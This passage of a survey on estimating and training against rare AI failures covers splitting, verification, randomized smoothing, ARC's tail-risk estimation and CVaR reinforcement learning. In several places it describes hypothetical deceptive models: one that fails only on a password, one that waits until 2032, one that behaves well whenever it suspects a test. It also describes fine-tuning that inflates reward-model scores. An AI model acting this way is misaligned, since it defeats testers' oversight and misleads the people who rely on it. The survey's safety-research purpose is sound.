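Splitting suits answer length because length rises gradually, but harmfulness may not. If 95% of answers are plain refusals with a score of zero, the worst 10% include some of those refusals, so the first threshold does not separate promising prompts from the rest. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that tied scores like these can bias their estimates.

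Partly written answers can provide the missing gradation. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers to one prompt and give them equal weights that add up to 1. At intervals, they pause and group the partial answers by how likely each seems to end in failure. Every group then gets about the same number of continuations, which share the group's total weight equally. For example, if a group that seems likely to fail has only one partial answer, with a weight of 0.001, that answer might be replaced by 100 copies with a weight of 0.00001 each. The final weights of the failed answers add up to the estimated failure rate.

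The original model generates all the text, and the estimate is unbiased however the tester sorts the answers, though poor sorting makes it less precise. Because the weights always add up to 1, no sample can have the enormous weight that sometimes makes importance sampling unreliable. The tester can also change the definition of failure afterwards and reuse the same samples.

### Splitting inside the model, and how to score an estimate

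In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same small models and target tokens as Wu and Hilton, but applied splitting to the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. They fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to activations from ordinary inputs and sampled from it. The severity score is the target token's lead over its strongest competitor, and the event occurs when this lead passes zero.

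Activations vary continuously, so they are easier to alter slightly than text. The method also avoids many of the zero estimates that searches over inputs gave for the rarest tokens. But it estimates a probability under the fitted distribution, and some activations it reaches may not correspond to any real input. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe it as a way to estimate risk rather than to certify safety.

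Wu and Hilton also show that the ranking of methods depends on how their errors are scored. They scored each estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. This gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, so they first adjusted all the estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which a tester would not have in practice.

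Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite. For a true rate μ and an estimate m, it is

∫ from μ to m of (t − μ) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when m is zero, and α controls the balance between the two kinds of error. Setting ε = 0 and α = 2 gives the earlier score. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low is penalized about as much as one ten times too high. The penalties are then rescaled so that the same relative error counts about equally for common and rare events.

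With α = 1.5, their splitting method had the lowest penalty on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the best of Wu and Hilton's methods on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the best method recombined parts of different activations as if they were independent. It tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities, which helps when underestimates are penalized more. The reference rates for the rarest tokens are themselves uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference rate has a relative standard error of 48%.

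### What the tester needs

| Method | Source of chance | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | The model's weights and the exact probability of each input |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers | The weights, to build the proposal and compute token probabilities |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers | The weights, to train a copy |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Answers | Logits (the scores behind the token probabilities) from the model and a less safe variant |
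| Liu and colleagues | Answers | The ability to continue partial answers, and internal activations to sort them |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | Final-layer activations and the output layer |
| Kim and colleagues | Inputs | Only replies, with a template and known correct answers |
| Eshra and colleagues | Inputs | Only replies, with a graded score |

A developer can use any of these methods on its own model, but an outside auditor who can only send prompts and read replies has far fewer options. The last two methods in the table work with artificial prompts. Angell and colleagues suggest developing proposals that require only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer. A company could then allow such tests without handing over its weights.

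### When the search misses a kind of failure

Suppose a model can fail in two ways, A with a probability of one in a million and B with a probability of nine in a million. The search finds only A and produces a proposal distribution in which half the samples are A failures and B has a probability of one in 100 million. In 1,000 samples, the tester sees about 500 A failures, each with a weight of 0.000002. She estimates a failure rate of one in a million, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.06 in a million, but the true rate is ten in a million.

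The estimate is still unbiased. In about one of every 100,000 such tests, a B failure appears with a weight of 900 and raises the estimate to 0.9. These huge overestimates bring the average up to the correct value, but almost every test gives an estimate ten times too low, with a misleadingly narrow interval.

Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage, and note that training a proposal to produce more failures can cause it, because the proposal concentrates on the few kinds of failure that are easiest to find. The observed weights do not reveal the problem. In the example, all 500 weights are equal, which makes the proposal look excellent. Repeating the search would probably find A again.

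Splitting can fail in the same way if the route to a failure does not pass through moderately bad outcomes. Suppose a model behaves well unless the prompt contains a certain password. Prompts that nearly match the password get ordinary answers, so the early levels are no more likely to keep them than other prompts. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, which summarizes a study by Wu and Hilton, gives a more extreme example. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. Importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero, although the true probability is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

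Defensive sampling reduces the weight of unknown failures but does little to find them, because samples from the true distribution find them no faster than an ordinary random test does. If a tenth of the 1,000 samples came from the true distribution, the weight of a B failure would drop from 900 to about 10, but the chance of seeing one would still be only about 0.1%.

Steering is therefore much better at proving danger than at proving safety. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time, so dividing the estimate by 20 gives a lower bound with 95% confidence. The bound holds however many kinds of failure the search missed, provided that the tester fixes the proposal before drawing the final samples. In the example, the tester can certify a failure rate of at least one in 20 million. A thousand random samples would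 almost certainly contain no failures and give a lower bound of zero.

No similar argument gives an upper bound. If a tenth of the samples come from the true distribution, only that tenth is sure to help bound the rate of failures the search missed. After n samples in total without a new kind of failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures is about 30/n, ten times as high as if every sample had come from the true distribution.

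## The case for proof and search over inputs instead of sampling

Random and steered sampling both estimate how often a model fails under some distribution of inputs. Those who prefer proof or search object that this is the wrong quantity for the failures they fear most. For example, a model might misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain password. If ordinary users type the password once in a trillion prompts, the failure rate is one in a trillion, but an attacker who learns the password can cause a failure every time. The trigger can also be an event that nobody controls. Hilton's (2025) talk *Low probability estimation* describes a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A test on today's queries would find no failures, but the failure rate in 2032 could be close to 100%.

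Protecting against such a model requires a bound on its worst-case behavior over a stated set of inputs. A tester can search the set for a bad input or try to prove that it contains none.

### The argument for worst-case performance

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argued in 2018 that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough for powerful AI systems, because one failure could quickly do irreversible damage. He distinguished benign failures, in which the system performs badly in an unfamiliar situation, from malign failures, in which it keeps acting competently but towards a goal that nobody intended. He thought eliminating every benign failure was neither necessary nor possible, but hoped to rule out malign failures even in the worst case.

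He also explained why more testing might not be enough. If the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, testing a thousand times as long uncovers only about ten more failures. A deployment with a million times as much use as the test would encounter about 20 failures that the testers missed.

He was hopeful because he thought a network becomes competent only at what it does during training. A malign failure requires competence, so the parts of the network that produce the failure must also have been active during training, when they led to good behavior. Someone who understood those parts might recognize the danger without finding the input that triggers it. But nobody knows how to show that such an inspection has revealed every way the model could fail.

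### What a search can show

If a tester finds an input with a loss of 50, the worst case is at least 50, but if her search finds nothing, the worst case could still be the largest loss possible. Such a search also does not limit the failure rate, as a random sample with no failures would, because the tester did not draw her inputs at random from those the model will receive in use.

Research on image classifiers shows that a failed search for inputs that cause errors can be misleading. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that many proposed defenses withstood the attacks known at the time and then failed against stronger ones.

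Adversarial training uses each failure found as a new training example. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) applied this to a classifier meant to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and gave human attackers a software tool to help them find mistakes. After training, the attackers needed about twice as long to find a mistake, but they still found them, and it was unclear how many remained.

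### Bound propagation through a small network

A proof has to cover every input in the set, including infinitely many that nobody tries. Bound propagation does this by calculating the range of values each layer of a network can produce from the range of values entering it.

Consider a network with two neurons and one input x, which can be any number from −1 to 1. One neuron computes a = max(0, x), the other computes b = max(0, −x), and the network outputs a + b. The aim is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

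The simplest method tracks only the range of each neuron. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows for a and b both being 1, although a is 1 only when x = 1 and b is 1 only when x = −1.

A better method tracks how each neuron depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never exceeds the line (1 + x)/2, and max(0, −x) never exceeds the line (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves 1, so the output is at most 1. This proves the claim, and 1 is the exact maximum.

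In larger networks the straight lines fit less well, and the error grows from layer to layer. The verifier then splits the inputs into cases, and each split settles whether one neuron is on or off. In the example, b is always 0 when x is positive and a is always 0 when x is negative, so even the simplest method gives a maximum of 1 in each case. With 100 undecided neurons there could be 2^100 cases, or about 10^30, so verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a case further only if its bound is still too loose.

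### The state of neural-network verification

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the field's annual contest. Each tool receives a network, a property to check and a time limit. It earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

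Many of the networks in the competition are small. One for avoiding aircraft collisions has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. Among the largest is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, included in an attempt to scale up. The properties for VGG-16 cover changes ranging from a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 of an image's color values. Teams attempt the networks in the competition but may not be able to prove most of a given network's properties.

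Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because they use more kinds of nonlinear operations. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verification would be feasible. The verifier has to prove that the classification stays the same when every color value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small language models in Angell and colleagues' tests, has nearly 60 times as many parameters as VGG-16, and a useful safety property for it would have to cover all the ways of wording a request.

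Even a finished proof may not fully cover the network in use. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation, so the outputs of the network in the proof and the one in use can differ slightly. Earlier competitions allowed for this rounding by accepting counterexamples that met a property's conditions only to within a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a property while another found a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions with no tolerance when the organizers run the network on a fixed software setup. Borderline cases may still come out differently on another setup.

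### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem of size by building a new classifier around the network instead of analyzing the network itself. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ for each color value, where color values range from 0 to 1.

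Suppose the network gives the most common answer with probability at least p_A, and every other answer with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the new classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values. Since p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A, one can use R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or 1.16. A change of that size spread evenly over 1,000 color values would move each of them by about 9 steps on the usual 255-step scale.

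The proof is based on the worst network consistent with p_A. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance d, that network gives the original answer with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, this probability falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5 and reaches 50% at 1.16, where another answer could become the most common one. The result holds for any network, whatever its size. It is also the best possible given only p_A and p_B, because for any larger change, some network with the same p_A and p_B would give a different smoothed answer.

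This worst-case certificate depends on a random sample, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and calculated a lower confidence bound on p_A, allowing a 0.1% chance of error. As with a run of clean trials, if the network gives the same answer on all 688 of 688 noisy copies, p_A is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, which gives the radius of 1.16. Doubling the radius would require the same answer on about 4.2 million copies.

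Sampling is safer here than in a test of deployed behavior because the tester generates the noise herself, so the samples are independent and come from exactly the distribution in the theorem. The certificate covers every small change to the image, including those an attacker chooses after seeing the network.

Robustness has a cost in accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

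| Certified radius | Images classified correctly with that radius certified | Images classified correctly without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each certificate covers one image and took 110 seconds to compute. It applies only to changes within the radius, and turning a photograph on its side would usually be a much larger change. The method does not extend easily to the language model failures that worry people, because it is hard to define a distance between texts that places all the harmful versions of a request close together.

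### Estimating tail risk from a network's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to address those failures without finding an input that causes one. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm. A second program, the catastrophe detector, outputs 1 if a suggested action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC assumes that the detector is too slow to check every action once the assistant is deployed, but fast enough to use in training. ARC wants to estimate the probability that the detector outputs 1 when the assistant's project descriptions are drawn from a given distribution, then train the assistant to lower that estimate.

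ARC treats a red team, a group of people who try to make the model fail, as a source of a distribution of inputs. Even if the team never finds a catastrophic input, its method has some small probability of producing one, which ARC wants to estimate. A deceptive model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will occasionally mistake a test for real use. Suppose this happens once in a trillion inputs, far too rarely for sampling to catch. Catastrophic plans are complicated, so a harmless model would produce one by accident far less often. An estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand could therefore still be accurate enough to tell the two models apart.

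To make such an estimate without sampling, an analyst can look for the conditions inside the network that would together cause a catastrophe. If three independent conditions each hold on one input in a million, all three hold together on one in 10^18. Nobody could observe an event that rare by sampling, but the analyst could work out the three probabilities separately and multiply them. This method relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

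ARC's basic method resembles bound propagation, but it passes an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer instead of a range, so it gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound. The estimate can be wrong when two layers repeat the same calculation. ARC describes a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. An estimator that cannot capture how the function behaves treats the two results as independent coin flips and puts the probability of a 1 at 50%.

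When ARC set out this program in 2024, its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling, and Wu and Hilton's experiments on small language models had the same outcome. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear success in a simpler setting, using multilayer perceptrons, which lack a transformer's attention mechanism, with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The algorithm describes the values in each layer by their means, covariances and higher-order quantities that measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. It uses the network's weights to calculate these quantities from one layer to the next, without running any inputs through the network.

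For networks of fixed depth and sufficient width, the algorithm provably reaches a given small error with less computation than random sampling, by a factor proportional to the width. Tests on rare events used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. With about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the algorithm's typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. A random sample of that size would contain such an event only about 1% of the time. The algorithm remained more accurate than the alternatives until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

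The advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. In estimating average outputs, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. A more serious limitation is that these networks are untrained. Wu and colleagues have good guarantees only for random networks, and training gives the weights a structure that random weights lack. ARC acknowledged in 2024 that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate of its catastrophic behavior.

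The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to solve this by recording structure as training creates it. The group does not yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of how to turn such structure into a better estimate, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers. In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, offered $100,000 in prizes for better estimators. The contest used random networks. The organizers describe methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and remarkably hard. The final round closed to entries on October 17 and used networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

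A good estimator would still need a suitable distribution and detector. Testers can catch the model that waits for 2032 only if the distribution gives some probability to inputs that the model would accept as coming from 2032. The Alignment Research Center concedes that a model might wait for something testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve later. It also concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a reliable catastrophe detector. Its default plan uses a weaker, trusted model as the detector, but a stronger model might find harmful actions that the weaker one could not recognize.

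### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes a more ambitious use of proof. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a forbidden outcome.

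An AI system could write an ordinary program, such as a controller for a power plant, along with a proof that the program is safe. A small, well-understood checker could then confirm the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI or prove anything about a large neural network.

The main objection is that the world model and the specification are the hard part. A proof doesn't cover effects that the world model leaves out, and this is a problem even in simple engineering examples. In one benchmark from the 2026 verification competition, the task is to prove that a neural network can keep a small drone stable. To make the problem manageable, the benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a second neural network trained to approximate them. A successful proof would therefore establish that the controller stabilizes the approximation. The real drone could still crash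 if the approximation is poor or a gust of wind is stronger than the model allows.

Engineers can reduce that gap for a drone by measuring how it flies and allowing a margin for error. For an AI system that advises millions of people, the world model would have to predict how they react. The specification would also have to define harm precisely, but the Alignment Research Center notes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well. Christiano considered using a slow, trusted model of a human overseer as the specification, so that verification would transfer its reliability to a faster system. He recognized that the overseer model would then have to be reliable on every input.

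AI systems that write formal proofs make it easier to prove properties of ordinary software when someone can state those properties exactly. They help less with large neural networks, where a proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases and the desired property may be false. Proof alone also cannot establish that a world model matches reality. A proof that a payment program never sends money to an account outside an approved list is therefore a realistic goal. Proving that an AI assistant never talks someone into adding a fraudulent account to that list would require a mathematical model of how people respond to persuasion.

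## The case for training against the tail: risk-averse reinforcement learning

Sampling, extrapolation, search and proof are ways to assess how bad a given system's tail is. Supporters of risk-averse training would rather spend the effort on improving the tail, since learning that a model fails once in 10,000 uses does not make it fail less often. Ordinary training may do little to reduce rare failures, because it improves the average, which they barely affect. Systems A and B, for example, have the same mean loss, so training on the mean would not favor either. Training on the CVaR at 99% would favor A, which never loses 100.

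### Learning from the worst episodes

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward or a loss, and repeats these steps until the episode ends. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Policy-gradient methods run a batch of episodes, then adjust the policy to make the actions in the better episodes more likely. For a language model, each token is an action and each answer is an episode.

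Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out how to do this for CVaR. If L is the total loss of an episode and q is the quantile at level β, then

gradient of CVaR = E[(L − q) × G, given L ≥ q]

Here G is the change in the policy's parameters that would most increase the probability of the actions taken in that episode. Training moves the parameters the opposite way to make those actions less likely, and it moves them further the more the episode's loss exceeds q.

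The result follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which gives CVaR as a minimum over t. At the minimum, where t = q, a tiny change in t has no effect, so the gradient comes only from the change in the probabilities of the episodes. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary policy-gradient method to the worst episodes without subtracting q can give an arbitrarily large error. In ordinary policy-gradient training, subtracting a constant from the loss is optional because it doesn't bias the result.

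They trained a program to play Tetris well in its worst 5% of games. Clearing four lines at once scored 16 points, while clearing them one by one scored 4, so taking risks could raise the score. Their program scored lower on average than one trained on the average score, but higher in its worst games. It was less likely to leave deep gaps in the stack, which can bring a large score when filled but raise the stack in the meantime.

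The drawback is that this takes many episodes. In a batch of 1,000, only ten are in the worst 1%. The mildest of these sets the estimate of q and gets a weight of zero, so only nine of the 1,000 episodes determine the direction of the update. For the worst one in a million, a batch would need ten million episodes to have ten in the tail. Importance sampling helps here, as it does in testing. With 200 games per update and the worst 1% as the target, it made the Tetris program learn more than twice as fast.

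### Changing one's mind midway

Expected loss is easy to plan for because the expected total is the expected loss now plus the expected loss later. An agent can therefore work out the best last action for each state, then the best action before that, and so on back to the start. Losses already incurred don't affect which action is best. CVaR can't be divided into steps this way, because whether an outcome belongs to the worst 20% depends on everything else that could have happened.

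Suppose a delivery robot meets a road closure on 10% of days, and each closure costs 100. On the other 90% of days, it chooses between two routes. The safe route always costs 30. The short route has a 90% chance of costing nothing and a 10% chance of costing 50. The robot's owner wants the lowest average cost over the worst 20% of days.

| Route at the fork | CVaR at 80%, seen from the start | CVaR at 80%, seen from the fork |
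|---|---|---|
| Safe | 65 | 30 |
| Short | 72.5 | 25 |

Calculated from the start, the safe route is better, but a robot that recalculates at the fork will take the short route. Road closures make up half of the worst 20% of all days, so the other half includes only the worst ninth of the days that reach the fork. The original plan is therefore more cautious at the fork than a fresh calculation there.

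Static risk is the CVaR of the total loss as seen from the start, and a robot can achieve the best value only if it sticks to its original plan. Nested risk keeps the robot from changing its mind by calculating the CVaR at the last step, treating the result as a certain loss, and calculating the CVaR of that at the step before. The robot then plans to take the short route and takes it. But its nested risk is 62.5, while its average loss over the worst 20% of days is 72.5.

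Nested risk can also be far too high. If a disaster requires faults in two successive steps, each with a probability of 20%, it happens 4% of the time. The static CVaR for the worst 20% is a fifth of the loss from the disaster, but the nested risk is the full loss, as if the disaster were certain. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, call nested risk very conservative because it allows the worst to happen at every step.

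### Remembering enough to plan

Bäuerle and Ott proved in 2011 that an agent can keep to a static plan by remembering only the running total of its losses. With t fixed in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the agent only has to minimize the average amount by which its total loss exceeds t. It can do this by planning backwards, as long as it knows how much it has already lost. The planner then tries different values of t. For the robot the best is t = 30. The safe route's loss never exceeds 30 and the short route's loss exceeds it by 20 one time in ten, so the robot takes the safe route. The calculation is large because the running total can take any value.

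Chow and colleagues instead tracked the risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. At each step, their method divides the tail among the possible next states. For the robot, half of the tail goes to road closures and half to the fork, so the robot should judge the fork by its worst 11% of outcomes. Over those outcomes, the short route's average cost is 45 and the safe route's is 30, so the safe route is again better. They presented this as the first method with error guarantees relative to the best possible policy.

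Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the decomposition can produce the wrong policy. In their counterexample, the agent aims to maximize its average gain over the worst half of cases. Half the time, it gains 10 and has no choice to make. The other half, it can decline a gamble and gain nothing, or accept it for a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 50. The tail average is 0 if the agent declines and −14 if it accepts, but the decomposition gives a value of 4, which no policy can achieve.

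The error comes from the order in which the algorithm makes two choices. It first picks the best action for each way of dividing the tail between the two situations, then takes the division with the lowest result. A real agent has to commit to one action, and the worst division for that action may differ from the one the algorithm chose. At the algorithm's chosen division, declining and accepting look equally good, so it may accept the gamble. Using a finer grid of risk levels does not correct the error.

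Hau and colleagues point out that several other papers had relied on the same step. The decomposition is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and Bäuerle and Ott's method is unaffected. The direction of the error also matters for certification, because the algorithm's estimate of tail performance was better than any policy could achieve.

Chow and colleagues also gave a reason to train on CVaR even when the goal is a low average loss. They proved that the CVaR for the worst 1% equals the highest average loss that an adversary could cause by changing the environment's probabilities, provided that no episode becomes more than 100 times as likely. A policy with a good CVaR is therefore protected against a limited kind of distribution shift, but not against situations that had zero probability in training.

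### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of the total future reward for each action, while ordinary methods estimate only its mean. Dabney and colleagues (2018) trained a network that takes a quantile level as input and outputs that quantile of the reward. Averaging its outputs over the lowest levels gives a CVaR for each action, and the agent can pick the action with the highest CVaR. All episodes train the network, including those outside the tail.

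But an agent that does this in every state recalculates at the fork, like the robot that changes its mind. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes counterexamples by Lim and Malik (2022) in which such an agent ends up with a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested risk.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the best policy for CVaR generally depends on the episode's history, but cites several studies in which policies that ignore it worked well. The Tetris program was one of these simpler policies.

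### Blindness to success

In practice, an agent that trains only on its worst episodes may never learn from its best ones. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this blindness to success and demonstrates it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short path scores better on average, but a longer path around the zone scores better in the worst 5% of episodes.

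With standard CVaR training, the agent never learned to prefer the longer path. It took that path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes were in the worst 5%, so the training discarded them all. In most batches, the worst 5% consisted entirely of episodes in which the agent wandered without reaching the goal or the guard and scored −32. Their losses all equaled q, so L − q was zero for each and the gradient vanished.

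Larger batches make it harder to escape. Suppose 25% of episodes tie for the worst score and training uses only the worst 5% of episodes in each batch of 400. Greenberg and colleagues proved that the chance of getting even one informative batch out of a million is then below one in ten million. The theory behind CVaR gradients had usually assumed continuous rewards, which rules out such ties, but language model scores often tie, as when many answers are equally bad.

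Their remedy starts training on all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, so the agent can learn from successful episodes. It also uses the cross-entropy method to steer training towards dangerous conditions, such as mazes with expensive guards. Both parts were necessary in the maze. With gradual narrowing alone, the agent learned the short path, and with steering alone, it still failed to learn from successful episodes.

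They also tested the method on two other tasks. In a driving simulation, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely, and the aim was to do well in the worst 1% of episodes. The car ahead had a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each of its 20 decisions, so this happened in about 4% of episodes. The new method cut the average penalty in the worst 1% by 28% compared with the alternatives. Standard CVaR training, which is meant to improve this measure, did worse on it than training on the average. In the other task, allocating servers to user requests, standard CVaR training kept eight servers running at all times, while the new method kept five and added more during peaks.

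The method requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator. For a language model, a developer would need to know in advance which kinds of prompt are dangerous, or have a way to find them.

### Fine-tuning language models on their worst answers

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its original version. The training optimizes the average score, so many good answers can make up for a terrible one.

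Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted the approach of Greenberg and colleagues to RLHF. They first trained on whole batches of answers, then gradually dropped the highest-scoring ones until only a set share of the lowest-scoring remained. In one task, GPT-2 had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The risk-averse models also wrote less toxic text, but their reviews were slightly less fluent.

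This was early evidence that the idea works, though on models that are now very old. The scores are averages over all answers to the hardest prompts, so they do not measure how bad the worst answers were. Training also used broad tails. The settings compared for movie reviews kept the worst 20% to 40% of each batch.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the need to train a separate model for each risk level. Their model takes the risk level as an input, so it can be more cautious when giving medical advice than when writing fiction. A small network converts the level into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention parameters, which adds about 1% to its size. A second network predicts where the tail begins for each prompt and level, which replaces t in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

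They trained at five levels, from the worst 10% to the worst 90% of answers, and tested at levels in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and further tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table compares their model with models trained by the method of Chaudhary and colleagues, using average scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers. Higher is better.

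| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive reviews, worst 20% | Positive reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained separately for the level tested | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model for all levels | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

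The harmlessness results are good evidence for training against the tail. Training on the worst 90% of answers, which is close to training on the average, left the worst 20% much more harmful than training on the worst 10% did. The model trained on the worst 10% also did better on the worst 80%, so there was no trade-off here. For reviews there seems to be one, but those scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so the differences are uncertain.

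The single adjustable model nearly matched the separately trained ones. Stating the desired risk level in the untrained model's prompt worked badly, giving a harmlessness score of 0.98 on the worst 20%. A different language model, used as a judge, preferred the separately trained models' answers to the adjustable model's in 56% of comparisons at the 20% level and in 52% to 53% at the other levels. Liu and colleagues did not have people rate the answers, and they leave open how a developer should choose the risk level.

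Their objective also gives little weight to a few prompts that reliably produce disasters, because it takes the CVaR over the answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. For system B, the objective for the worst 1% is 10 if every query carries the same small risk, but only 0.1, the same as the mean, if one query in a thousand causes the loss every time. Chaudhary and colleagues select the worst answers across a whole batch of prompts, which would catch both kinds of failure if they appeared in the batch.

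### When the reward model has a heavy tail

All of this training depends on the reward model, which makes mistakes. The usual safeguard is the penalty for moving away from the original model, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed each answer's probability. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this safeguard can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

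Suppose the original model has a probability of t⁻³ of writing an answer whose score is inflated by more than t. The new model behaves like the original 99.9% of the time and otherwise writes an answer inflated by more than 10,000, which raises its average score by at least 10. The original model writes such an answer with probability 10⁻¹², so the new model makes it a billion times as likely, and the KL divergence is about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02. If the new model instead departs from the original only once in 100,000 answers, but with a score inflated by more than a million, the average still rises by at least 10 and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The average reward can therefore rise by any amount with almost no KL penalty, while the true quality of the answers hardly changes.

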